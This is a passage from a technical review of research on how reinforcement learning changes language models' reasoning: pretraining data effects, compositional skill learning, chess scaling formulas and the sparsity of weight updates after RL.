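In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical web pages, code and up to three collections of solved problems. TinyGSM's solutions are short Python programs, OpenMathInstruct1's use another style of code, and OpenMathInstruct2's are written in prose. The researchers could therefore tell from an answer's format which collection it resembled.

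They then ran RL on the GSM8K training questions. A 150-million-parameter model that had seen all three collections switched almost entirely to TinyGSM-style programs within one pass through the questions, and its accuracy rose fastest during the switch. Its pass@64 fell slightly towards the end. A stronger KL penalty preserved some prose answers and kept pass@64 stable, at about the same pass@1. (Yue and colleagues had found that a small penalty made coverage worse.)

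RL usually, but not always, moved the model to the format in which the base model was most accurate. One model started RL with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in TinyGSM's, and RL moved it to TinyGSM's. Zhao and colleagues then doubled the OpenMathInstruct1 data in the pretraining mix. The new model started with similar shares and was still more accurate in the TinyGSM format, yet RL moved it to the OpenMathInstruct1 format and its overall accuracy dropped. Neither a format's initial frequency nor its initial accuracy fully predicts whether RL will amplify it.

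Some of the improvement came from sources other than choosing a format. A model pretrained on TinyGSM alone became more accurate under RL, while its programs became more uniform, even in their quotation marks. Training on GSM8K also improved the 1-billion-parameter models' accuracy on the harder MATH-500 questions, as the table shows (pass@1 in percent).

| Solved problems in the pretraining mix | Before RL | After RL |
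|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| TinyGSM, four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | 8.6 | 12.6 |
| TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4 | 43.6 |
| All three | 33.4 | 43.8 |

Adding OpenMathInstruct2, which contains problems modelled on the MATH training set, to the pretraining data raised scores by almost 29 points before RL started. RL then widened the gap, adding about 10 points to the models trained on this collection and 4 or 5 to the others.

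### Why Qwen gained more than Llama

The same idea may explain why RL often works better on Qwen than on Llama. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with identical RL on Countdown, an arithmetic game. In one of their examples, the player has to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 does. Both models scored low at first, but after 250 updates Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

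The researchers had another model label four habits in the answers: checking a result, backtracking from a failed attempt, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before RL, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama did. Using a larger Llama model didn't eliminate the difference, since even the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 seldom backtracked.

To test whether the habits caused the gain, Gandhi and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on Countdown solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed chosen habits. After this step, which they call *priming*, Llama matched Qwen under RL if the examples included backtracking. Llama stayed at about 30% to 35% when the examples contained an empty chain of thought or one padded with placeholder tokens to the same length as the real ones, so longer answers alone were not enough.

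Llama did just as well when every priming example ended in a wrong answer. Such an example can still show how to search, for instance by trying 30 × 3, rejecting 90 as too large, and moving on to other combinations. Llama evidently didn't need Claude's correct answers, but it still learned a method from a stronger model, so priming is a kind of distillation. The result supports the claim that a model's habits before RL affect what RL can achieve, but it is weaker evidence that Llama already had the ability before priming.

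Gandhi and colleagues go further and call the habits a precondition for effective learning, arguing that RL can amplify only what appears in successful answers. Other results suggest this is too strong. Mistral-Small-24B acquired most of its checking and backtracking during RL, and in the runs that Kou and colleagues tracked, models became far more accurate while rarely writing "wait". Countdown probably depends on these habits more than most mathematics does, because a player has to try many combinations. Models can also check their work without spelling it out. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another.

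Priming used Countdown problems, and it could have taught Llama something specific to the game. So Gandhi and colleagues also continued pretraining Llama on mathematical web pages filtered to contain more of the four habits. Llama then improved under RL at the same rate as Qwen.

*OctoThinker* (2025) applies the same remedy to Llama on a larger scale, in two stages of mid-training. The first steadily improves the model's mathematical ability. In the second, the developers lower the learning rate, which strengthens the effect of whatever data they add, and split the model into versions with different styles of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues report that Llama models with this kind of mid-training perform about as well after RL as stronger Qwen base models. Llama's poor results in many of the experiments described earlier may therefore come from its training text rather than its design.

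### How much exposure is enough

Zhang and colleagues measured how much pretraining on a subject a model needs before RL can build on it. They generated arithmetic word problems from graphs in which each quantity depends on others, and measured difficulty by the number of operations a problem requires. The same graph can become a story about animals in zoos or schools in cities. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of these problems, then trained it by RL with GRPO on about 200,000 samples. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, to exclude lucky guesses.

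In the main exposure experiment, the pretraining text contained zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations, while any school problems had only two. RL then trained the model equally on both kinds of problems, at all difficulties. When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining text, the model failed to learn to solve harder ones during RL. At 1%, it learned to solve school problems with up to 20 operations. RL could transfer the long chains of steps from zoo problems to school problems, but only if the model had already learned to handle the vocabulary and basic relations of the school stories.

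Less than 1% can be enough for transfer. In another experiment, school problems again made up only 0.1% of the pretraining text but covered the full range of difficulty. RL then produced substantial transfer to them, even when it used only zoo problems. The content of the rare examples evidently matters as well as their number.

The mix of questions used in RL also matters. When simple school problems made up 1% of the pretraining data, RL brought little transfer if school problems were 1% or less of the RL questions. When they were 10% of the RL questions, pass@128 on school problems rose by more than 76 points, and larger shares added little.

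### Problems just beyond current ability

Zhang and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the RL problems. They pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations. The pretrained model solved some problems with 11 to 14 operations in 128 attempts, but almost none with 15 to 20.

RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations worked best. It raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, both at that difficulty and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were longer than any in the model's pretraining or RL data. RL on problems with 17 to 20 operations made little progress, as one would expect when almost no answer earns a reward. RL on problems from the pretraining range also stalled. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing problems that a model usually fails but sometimes solves, and choosing new ones as it improves.

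They use these results to reconcile the two positions on RL. The evidence that RL can extend ability is good, because the base model almost never solved the longest problems and the checker verified every step. The result for problems that pretraining covered well is less informative, because the base model's pass@128 on problems with up to 10 operations was already close to 100% and no method could have raised it much.

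Including harder problems in pretraining improved the model both before and after RL, but RL added the most when pretraining had only partly covered those problems. When problems of 8 to 10 operations made up 20% of the pretraining text, RL raised pass@128 on the longest problems by more than 22 points. The gain was smaller when they made up a larger share.

Mid-training can provide some of the missing preparation. Splitting a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the longest problems. But this advantage depends on the budget and the measure. In the tests with larger budgets, RL alone had the highest pass@128 on the longest problems, while mostly mid-training with a little RL had the highest pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations.

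### Predicting the result of RL in chess

Shen and colleagues mainly changed the amount of training text, whereas the previous experiments changed its content. Their models ranged from 5 million to 1 billion parameters and learned chess from as many as 52 billion tokens of human games from Lichess. Four tokens describe each move: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches, and a flag for special cases such as check. The researchers removed every training game that reached a position used in their puzzles, so the models could not recall the solutions.

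For SFT, the researchers had a pretrained model generate possible continuations from each puzzle position. They listed these as a chain of thought made of moves, then added the continuation that a chess engine rated best. During RL, a model earned a reward of 1 if it found every move of the puzzle's single correct line, and 0 otherwise. The researchers ran RL from 36 starting points that differed in model size and amount of pretraining.

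The best predictor of a model's score after RL was its pretraining loss, the average negative log-probability it gives to the actual next token in games it has not seen. On puzzles of intermediate difficulty, the results fit

pass@1 = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − 20),

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, and C the computation spent on RL, in arithmetic operations. When C is 10^20, the second term vanishes and f(L) is the predicted score. The fitted curve gives 24% for a loss of 0.50 and 43% for a loss of 0.45. The function g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL computation. It grows with both T and N, but about twice as strongly with T.

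The rank correlation between pretraining loss and score strengthened during RL, from −0.93 at 10^16 operations to −0.99 at 10^20. A plausible reason is that a model with a lower loss gives more probability to good moves, so its groups of answers contain a success more often. The formula holds only while scores are still rising and does not predict where they level off. Only the 20-million-parameter models trained long enough to estimate that. Their projected ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for models with a lower pretraining loss.

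### Dividing computation between pretraining and RL

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide when to stop pretraining and start RL. For the 20-million-parameter model, the share of computation spent on RL that gave the best pass@1 rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. When Shen and colleagues also used their formula to choose the model size, the best RL share rose from about 20% at budgets where the 50-million-parameter model was best to 28% where the 680-million-parameter model was best. Many splits near the best one do almost as well, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact shares.

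The fitted curves suggest why the share grows. Early in pretraining, the loss falls quickly, and a small fall can nearly double the score after RL, so starting RL early doesn't make up for a weaker model. Later, returns to pretraining fall faster than returns to RL. For a model of fixed size, doubling the pretraining tokens reduces the effect of one more token on the loss to about 31% of what it was, while doubling the RL computation reduces the effect of one more unit to 50%.

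The best division between pretraining and RL is different for a developer who needs at least one of several attempts to be correct. RL raised pass@16 for the 20-million-parameter model, mostly at the beginning. For the larger models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat under RL and sometimes fell slightly, while more pretraining often improved it.

### Which moves RL makes more likely

To find out why, Shen and colleagues compared the probability of every legal move before and after RL in a 50-million-parameter model. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the three most likely. On harder puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that was already the most likely and left the correct move outside the top three.

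Suppose three puzzles each need a single move. On the first, reinforcement learning raises the correct move's probability from 30% to 80%, and pass@16 hardly changes because it was already 99.7%. On the second, the probability rises from 4% to 30%, and pass@16 jumps from 48% to 99.7%. On the third, it falls from 4% to 1% because a wrong move has become more likely, and pass@16 drops from 48% to 15%. Across many puzzles, gains like the second and losses like the third can largely cancel in pass@16, while average pass@1 still rises.

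Shen and colleagues conclude that RL does more than sharpen the model's distribution. They tested whether raising the probabilities before RL to a single exponent, as power sampling does, would reproduce the probabilities after RL. After 750 updates the best exponent was 1.35, so RL had sharpened the distribution on average, but this uniform sharpening accounted for only 17% of the difference between the two distributions. RL changed the probabilities at some positions far more than at others.

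The evidence for discovery is weaker than "nearly absent" suggests, though. A move with a 4% probability would appear at least once in 128 attempts more than 99% of the time, so by the sampling test many of these moves were present before RL. The comparison also leaves out what SFT had already changed. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model put about 95% of its probability on a wrong move, SFT spread that probability over many candidates, and RL then made the correct move the most likely.

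The chains of thought changed in a similarly limited way. During RL they came to include more and better alternatives, but they did not extend further ahead. Few contained the full correct line to a depth of even four half-moves.

### From small models to large ones

Shen and colleagues also tested their formula on ordinary text, using a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model that they pretrained on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematics. They applied the same SFT and RL to 14 checkpoints from this run. Checkpoints with lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, and each tenfold increase in RL computation raised the score more for checkpoints that had seen more text. This gives some support to the chess result, but loss and amount of data change together when there is only one model and one training text, so the experiment can't show which of them matters. It also can't show that loss would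 rank models trained on different texts, and *Echo Chamber* shows that the choice of text alone can greatly change the outcome.

Specific numbers may not carry over to models of other sizes. Zhao and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on the same three collections as their smaller one. RL made the smaller model converge on TinyGSM's programs but made the larger one converge on prose, even though prose had been the larger model's rarest format and its programs had been more accurate before RL.

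The chess formula is also least accurate when it has to predict results for models larger than those it was fitted to. Shen and colleagues left out each model size in turn, refitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing results. The typical error was less than 2 percentage points for each of the three smaller sizes and nearly 5 points for the largest. They add that chess has a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, can be verified exactly and requires no knowledge of the world, and they don't offer their figures as predictions for language models.

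The exposure threshold is even harder to apply to large models, because it could depend on the share of the text or on the number of examples. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 0.1% of the text (10 million tokens) was too little and 1% (100 million tokens) was enough. But 100 million tokens would be less than 0.001% of the 14.8 trillion used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base. A large model has therefore had enough exposure to a huge range of subjects if the threshold depends on the number of examples, but to very few if it depends on the share.

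The direction of the effect has better support. Changing the text used before RL changed what RL achieved in 3-billion-parameter Llama models too, and replacing "okay" with "chicken" in the mid-training text of a 7-billion-parameter model changed which opening brought out its reasoning. The text a model sees before RL seems to determine whether RL has any successes to learn from, how quickly it improves on them, and to some extent which style of answer it makes dominant.

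After RL, a model may be able to do things that were not in its pretraining text. Zhang and colleagues' model solved problems with 15 to 20 operations, although the longest in its pretraining text had 10, so it must have combined familiar steps into longer chains than any in that text. Abdulsalam and colleagues' symbol-rewriting puzzles raise the same possibility for a different kind of task.

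## Whether reinforcement learning combines old skills into new ones

In the earlier five-step example, making each step more reliable raised the success rate about 70-fold, and the effect is even larger for longer solutions. If a model gets each of ten independent steps right 30% of the time, it completes all ten in about 6 of every million attempts, so 1,024 attempts would include a correct solution 0.6% of the time. If RL raises each step to 80%, one attempt succeeds 11% of the time, and 16 attempts include a success 84% of the time. RL can therefore make a problem that looked impossible under repeated sampling solvable without teaching the model any new step.

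RL could teach a model to solve ten-step problems without rewarding any ten-step solutions at the start. The model could first practise the steps on shorter problems, where it succeeds often enough to learn.

### Practising one step at a time

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang and colleagues tested this by using RL to train models on problems with one operation each, then evaluating them on 800 problems with two to five operations. They built four systems of calculation with unusual notation for the problems. One imitates the rotors of an Enigma cipher machine. To combine two settings, the model adds the letters in each position, counting A as 0 and starting again at A after Z, so A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The other systems use coded movements along a line, knitting instructions and the moves of a Rubik's cube. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families,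 and most had already been trained to follow instructions.

Before RL, the models failed some of the test problems in all 128 attempts. After RL, the success rate was at least 12.5% on 22.6% of these problems, and it averaged 60% across that group. The researchers also tested each operation in a chain separately and multiplied the accuracies. For the RL-trained models, this product correlated strongly with accuracy on the whole problem (coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96), as one would expect if better single steps produced the gain.

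The change in each step may have been fairly modest. A model that fails all 128 attempts at a problem could still have a success rate of up to about 2.3%. If the problem takes five independent steps, a 2.3% success rate requires 47% accuracy per step, and a 60% success rate requires 90%. Llama and Gemma models also lost accuracy on single operations they had already mastered, because RL maximises average reward and can weaken one skill while improving others.

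### When a model has the steps but doesn't join them

Multiplying step accuracies assumes that the model attempts every step in the right order, but *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where the model usually doesn't.

The researchers wrote 25 functions that transform a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. In the first stage of training, they gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the code of one function at a time and had it work out the output. They kept the correct answers, deleted the code from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples, so that it had to memorize what each function did.

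The second stage used nested functions, and the model was not shown their code. If the inner function removes repeated neighbouring letters and the outer one reverses the string, "tiheass" becomes "tiheas" and then "saehit". RL rewarded only the correct final string. The test problems used functions that the model had learned in the first stage but that were not used in RL. The table gives accuracy after three versions of the second stage.

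| Second stage | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

RL on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%. If errors were independent, the model should have solved about 81% of the pairs and 73% of the triples. Some functions lengthen the string and make the next step harder, but that could hardly explain why accuracy fell almost to zero. Yuan and colleagues had another model classify the answers to three-function problems. It classified more than half as ignoring the nesting, for instance by applying just one function, and over 35% as misunderstanding it. After RL on pairs, no answers ignored the nesting, and most of the remaining errors came from getting an individual function wrong.

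RL on problems with at most two functions also helped with deeper nesting, raising accuracy on four functions from 1% to about 15%. With five functions, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with roughly a thousand. In Yue and colleagues' mathematics tests, by contrast, the base models caught up as the number of attempts increased. Yuan and colleagues argue that benchmarks made up mostly of problems the base model can already solve hide this kind of learning. But a widening lead doesn't prove that the starting model lacked the ability. If two different success rates on a problem are both above zero and add up to less than 100%, the difference in pass@k first grows with k and then shrinks, so the lead may have widened only because the starting model's success rate was very low, not because it was zero.

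The skill carried over to Countdown, the arithmetic game, even though RL had trained the model only on string tasks. A model fine-tuned on the basic skills of both tasks solved 17% of Countdown problems with three numbers. RL on single string functions raised this to 20%, and RL on both single and nested functions raised it to 35%. A model that had learned to nest string functions but lacked Countdown's basic skills failed completely.

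RL may instead have restored an ability to handle nested functions that fine-tuning, the first stage of training, had suppressed. Llama had probably seen many nested functions in pretraining, but all 116,000 fine-tuning examples applied one function and stopped, which could have taught it to ignore nesting. The transfer to Countdown also fits this explanation. It could be tested by telling the starting model to work outwards from the innermost function. If the model improved greatly, the ability would count as latent under the small-intervention test.

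### Whether separate practice is enough

Results from other experiments differ on whether a model that practises skills separately can combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that RL on pairs of mathematical skills often brought accuracy on each skill above 69%, but in almost all cases the models failed when a problem required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, while training on individual skills helped less with combined tasks.

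RL was more successful at combining skills in programming than in mathematics. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside a polygon. Each training problem had one complication, such as a moving container, gravity or several balls. After RL, the model's programs passed every test on 60% to 70% of problems with certain pairs of complications, up from almost none. They suggest that skills are easier to combine in code because a program can merge two modules, whereas a mathematical problem may need a new line of reasoning.

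These results are compatible if practicing skills separately is enough when the model already knows how to combine them. Evaluating a longer expression in Wang and colleagues' notation, or putting gravity and a moving container into one program, may require little beyond doing each part well. When combining the parts is what makes the task hard, as in Yuan and colleagues' nested functions, the model seems to need rewards for combining them.

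Even then, RL may need some initial success to build on. *Select and Improve* (2026) used problems that chain calculations in a finite field, a number system with a limited set of elements. RL on chains of three to five parts helped a lot if the earlier fine-tuning had included two-part chains. Without those two-part chains, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part. The paper describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' finding, but the length of the chains may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues ran RL on pairs, which their starting model could sometimes solve. A model that can't yet combine two parts will almost never earn a reward on a chain of three to five.

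Combining skills also helps on ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) links two problems so that the model needs the answer to the first to solve the second. Training on these pairs instead of separate problems raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter one. Since the models could already solve many of the chains, this is evidence that they became more reliable rather than able to solve new problems.

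The structure of a combination matters as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, sorted Countdown solutions by how their operations are nested. RL-trained models solved problems with more numbers than those in training and used arrangements they hadn't practised. They mastered balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones, and had persistent trouble when most of the nesting was on the right, as in a − (b × (c + d)).

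### Building shortcuts from known rules

Nobody outside Meta can say exactly how much nesting Llama's pretraining data contained. Abdulsalam and colleagues avoid this problem by pretraining a small network from scratch on rules they wrote themselves.

Each of 20 symbols can expand into one or more short strings, and each string can contract back into its symbol. One set of rules lets a expand to qs, q to nd, and s to iq. To contract ndiq to a single symbol, the network can write

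ndiq → qiq → qs → a.

The network was pretrained on random chains of these single-rule steps, both expansions and contractions. In RL, it had to contract a word to the symbol it came from, and it earned a reward if its answer was in the right format and ended in that symbol. The reward did not depend on whether the steps in between obeyed the rules.

Answers could be at most 256 tokens long. A solution that uses one rule at a time just fits at the first of five difficulty levels. Each later level needs one more step, so from level 2 on the network must find a shorter solution. The researchers gave the pretrained network 1,024 attempts at each of 16 problems per level. It solved 10 problems at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5. After RL on only the first three levels, it solved problems from levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts.

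It did so with two kinds of shortcut that never appeared in its pretraining text. A *macro* step merges consecutive contractions, such as qiq → a in the example. A *parallel* step makes independent contractions at once, such as ndiq → qs. At first, successful answers consisted mostly of single-rule steps. Macros started to spread after about 5,000 updates and overtook single-rule steps after about 12,500, and parallel steps became common later still. By the end, the network had already used most of the macros in its answers at earlier checkpoints, so it had built up a stock of shortcuts rather than finding each one by chance.

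The token limit weakens this evidence, because the pretrained network might have solved some of the hard problems with single-rule steps if it had been allowed longer answers. However, it solved only 10 of the 16 problems that fit within the limit, even with 1,024 attempts, so it would probably have failed often on longer chains too.

The pretraining text also determined whether shortcuts appeared. When it contained few contractions, RL never reliably produced shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues then made contractions more frequent in one version of the text without making them follow one another as often, but this hardly helped. The network apparently needed to train on several contractions in a row before RL could compress them into one step.

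### Why failed answers help

Rejection fine-tuning on the same problems improved the network faster at first, then levelled off. It produced some valid shortcuts but many more invalid ones, such as contracting a string in a way that no combination of rules allows. So RL did better by separating valid shortcuts from invalid ones, without trying more shortcuts overall.

Abdulsalam and colleagues explain this by the way GRPO uses failures. Suppose n of the G answers in a group are correct, and a certain kind of step appears in k₊ of the correct answers and k₋ of the wrong ones. Adding up the advantages of all the answers that contain the step gives

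√(n(G − n)) × (k₊/n − k₋/(G − n)).

The sign depends on the difference in brackets, so GRPO makes a step more common if it appears in a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones.

Suppose an invalid step appears in one of a group's two correct answers and five of its six wrong ones. The share of correct answers containing the step minus the share of wrong ones is 1/2 − 5/6, or −1/3, so GRPO makes the step less likely. Rejection fine-tuning discards the wrong answers and trains the model to imitate both correct ones, including the invalid step. If a valid macro appears in one correct answer and no wrong ones, both methods reinforce it.

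With unlimited samples and very small updates, rejection fine-tuning would push the network in the same direction as RL. The two differ because rejection fine-tuning imitates small batches of answers again and again. This may also partly explain why it did so badly on Yuan and colleagues' string functions, though its learning rate there was 20 times as high as in RL.

### Shortcuts in a pretrained language model

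Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B and logic circuits. An XOR gate outputs true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so B XOR B is always false and A XOR (B XOR B) simplifies to A. The researchers replaced the names of the gates with meaningless tokens and used SFT to teach Qwen what each gate does and how to remove one gate at a time. They then ran GRPO with a limit of 128 tokens per answer, which was again too few to solve the harder circuits one gate at a time.

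Before RL, Qwen rarely solved the harder circuits even with 1,024 attempts. After RL, with 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty. A program checked every step of these solutions and found no invalid steps. The table shows how often Qwen correctly used four shortcuts on the test circuits where they applied.

| Shortcut | Required during RL | Correct uses |
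|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The variable names changed from circuit to circuit, so Qwen couldn't have memorised the shortcuts as fixed strings. It also extended them to the third case, which it had not needed in RL. The first three shortcuts all remove a part that is always true or always false. The fourth works differently, and Qwen never used it.

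Qwen had almost certainly seen Boolean algebra in pretraining, and the SFT stage had trained it to work one gate at a time. As with the string functions, RL might have undone this recent habit. But the fourth shortcut is a standard textbook identity, so if RL had only restored Qwen's existing knowledge of algebra, one would have expected the model to use that shortcut at least occasionally.

### Learning a problem family from no recorded successes

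The previous experiments mostly used problems that the starting model could sometimes solve. Sun and colleagues also tried a family of problems in which Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none, even with 128 attempts at each. The family comes from their benchmark DELTA and is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a text language for describing the factories, so no model could have seen solutions in it. In this family, a factory has to accept robots whose tape contains a given sequence of colours.

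Training with GRPO made no progress when only programs that passed every test earned a reward, as the support argument would suggest. The researchers therefore first rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. Progress stopped after about 100 updates, with almost no fully correct programs. After they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more updates, then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

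Sun and colleagues call this *grokking*, a term for sudden improvement after a long period without visible progress. The model may have been learning throughout that period. At 768 programs per update, 450 updates test about 346,000 programs, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would yield about 35 correct ones. The problems in the family also share a method, so reinforcing it on one problem makes success on the others more likely. These gains compound, so the success rate can look flat for a long time and then rise steeply.

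The result is good evidence that RL can teach a model to solve problems it had failed in all 128 attempts. But partial credit gave the model information that a single right-or-wrong reward does not, and even with it, the success rate on a harder Manufactoria family stayed at zero. Practising on related puzzles about recognising colour patterns could replace partial credit in preparing the model for the target family, but practising on equally difficult puzzles that treated colours as binary digits could not.

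### Which strategies carry over to harder problems

Even when RL has taught a model a good method, the model may not use it on unfamiliar problems. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a function's code and an output, and asked for several inputs that would produce that output. One function replaces each digit with its difference from the next, and the last digit with its difference from the first, so both 1421 and 2532 give 3210. The model can work backwards from the output, or it can guess whole inputs and test them. Pang and Wang call these methods *derivation* and *enumeration*.

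After RL, the model scored about 91% on new functions of the same kind and used derivation in 85% of its answers. The researchers then made the problems harder by asking for more inputs, lengthening the output, or using functions that change the length of the string. On the three hardest sets, derivation fell below 50% of answers, and in many answers the model kept guessing until it reached the token limit. Accuracy on the length-changing functions was only 6%. The drop in derivation can't fully explain this low score, because the model still used derivation in 48% of those answers, and most of them must have failed too.

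Mixing in an equal number of problems with exactly one valid input helped. Suppose a function reverses a four-digit string and adds 1 to every digit, with 9 becoming 0. Given the output 3052, the model can subtract 1 from each digit to get 2941 and reverse it to get 1492. A random guess would be right once in 10,000 attempts, so almost all the reward goes to derivation. The model trained on this mix did about equally well on the original kind of problem, but it used derivation in 91% of its answers on the length-changing functions and was much more accurate there. Making three-quarters of the problems single-answer ones increased derivation further but reduced accuracy, partly because the model got less practice at finding several solutions.

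The two models' scores on six ordinary mathematics tests are weaker evidence that the strategy transfers. The model trained on the mixture averaged 39.8%, compared with 35.9% for the first model and 35.1% before RL. Most of its lead over the first model comes from seven more correct answers on three small competition tests.

A model that fails on harder problems may therefore still have learned a general method from RL, without learning to choose it reliably.

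### A new ability or a surfaced one

The two sides could accept all of these results and still disagree about how to describe them. If a model can carry out every step but almost never combines them, and RL makes it do so reliably, one side could say it gained a new ability and the other that it began to use one it already had.

The strongest reason to call the combined skill new is that it achieves things the parts did not. Llama knew the string functions well but could do almost nothing with three of them combined. After RL on pairs, it could handle deeper nesting, functions it had never combined in RL, and a different game. Remembered solutions couldn't have produced those results. A skill can be new even if its parts are old. Every proof consists of familiar kinds of inference and every program of familiar instructions, so if a new method required new parts, hardly anyone would ever learn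 one.

Defenders of the surfacing hypothesis can reply that RL succeeded only where earlier training had taught the prerequisites. The skill of nesting did not help in Countdown without the basic arithmetic, and the symbol-rewriting network found few shortcuts unless its pretraining text had chained contractions together. In Sun and colleagues' bouncing-ball experiment, success stayed near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively different solution, such as a perfectly repeating path. Defenders can also argue that if RL only raises the success rate of each step from 30% to 80%, it has made the old steps more reliable without adding a new one.

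Comparing a model's success rate on whole problems with the product of its step accuracies would partly settle whether RL combines skills or only makes each one more reliable. If the two roughly match before RL, more reliable steps can explain the later gain, and it is fair to call the gain "sharpening". If the success rate is far below the product, the model lacks a usable way of joining the steps. Qu's model is a clear case, since it had mastered each digit operation but never chained them correctly. RL that overcomes such a gap has done more than improve the steps.

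Pretraining could still have taught the model to combine these skills, and reinforcement learning could have recovered that ability after fine-tuning hid it. The symbol-rewriting experiment comes closest to ruling this out, because its pretraining text contained no combined steps and no fine-tuning came between pretraining and reinforcement learning. But it is also the experiment least like the training of a large language model, whose pretraining text contains many examples of people combining steps.

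## What changes inside the network

If RL teaches a model a new way to combine steps it already knows, that should leave some trace inside the network. Researchers have looked for such a trace in the weights, next-token predictions and activations by comparing a model before and after RL or at several points during training.

### How many weights change

The simplest comparison subtracts the weights before training from the weights after it. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did this for published models in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, counting a weight as unchanged if it moved by at most 0.00001. RL left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged (86% for R1-Zero), while SFT left only 6% to 15%. Several of the RL models learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but R1-Zero learned through GRPO.

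The changed weights were spread across nearly all the matrices, and the updates had almost full rank. So full training doesn't arrive at a rank-1 update on its own, even though rank-1 LoRA can score just as well. An update can be sparse without being low-rank. For example, changing only the diagonal of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix alters 0.02% of its weights, but the update has the highest possible rank.

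Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether training only the changed weights was enough to reproduce the results of a full run. They noted which weights a full run had changed, went back to the starting model, and repeated the run with all the other weights frozen. With an RL algorithm called PRIME, the restricted run scored 72.2% on MATH-500 and the full run 69.8%. The two final models matched on 90.5% of their weights.

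That agreement is less striking because the frozen weights match automatically. If the full run left 77% of the weights unchanged, as in the published PRIME model, only about 59% of the trained weights matched. The restricted run also needed a list of which weights to train, which only a full run could supply. In a test with preference data, two runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance, so the list depends partly on the model and partly on the random seed.

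SFT can also produce sparse updates. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while preference training on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty made almost no difference to sparsity. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the main cause is training on text the model already finds probable, which requires little change to the weights. This fits the surfacing hypothesis for any single update, but over a long run the model's text can become very different from what it produced at the start.

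### What rounding hides

Numerical precision explains part of the sparsity. Most of these models store weights in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.00012 apart. If each update moves a weight by 0.000001, it takes about 60 updates in the same direction before the stored value rounds to the next one.

Many training programs keep a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, where these small movements add up. Even then, *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that more than 99.4% of a small Qwen model's BF16 weights stayed the same at each GRPO update. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) traces the effect in a 30-billion-parameter model to the conversion into BF16, since many more weights changed in the 32-bit update. More weights also changed in FP16,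 which has finer steps than BF16.

The cutoff of 0.00001 hides other changes, mostly in very small weights. With a cutoff a thousand times smaller, the share of weights counted as unchanged in one PPO-trained model falls from 81% to 52%. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) uses a measure adapted to the spacing of BF16 values and finds that 36% to 92% of weights are unchanged after RL. After SFT, the figure is typically 0.6% to 19%. RL therefore still changes a smaller share of weights than SFT, but the claim that it changes only a small subnetwork partly reflects how computers store numbers.

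Rounding doesn't affect the result of the restricted run, because a model computes its answers with the rounded weights. Changes too small to alter those weights can't improve the answers.

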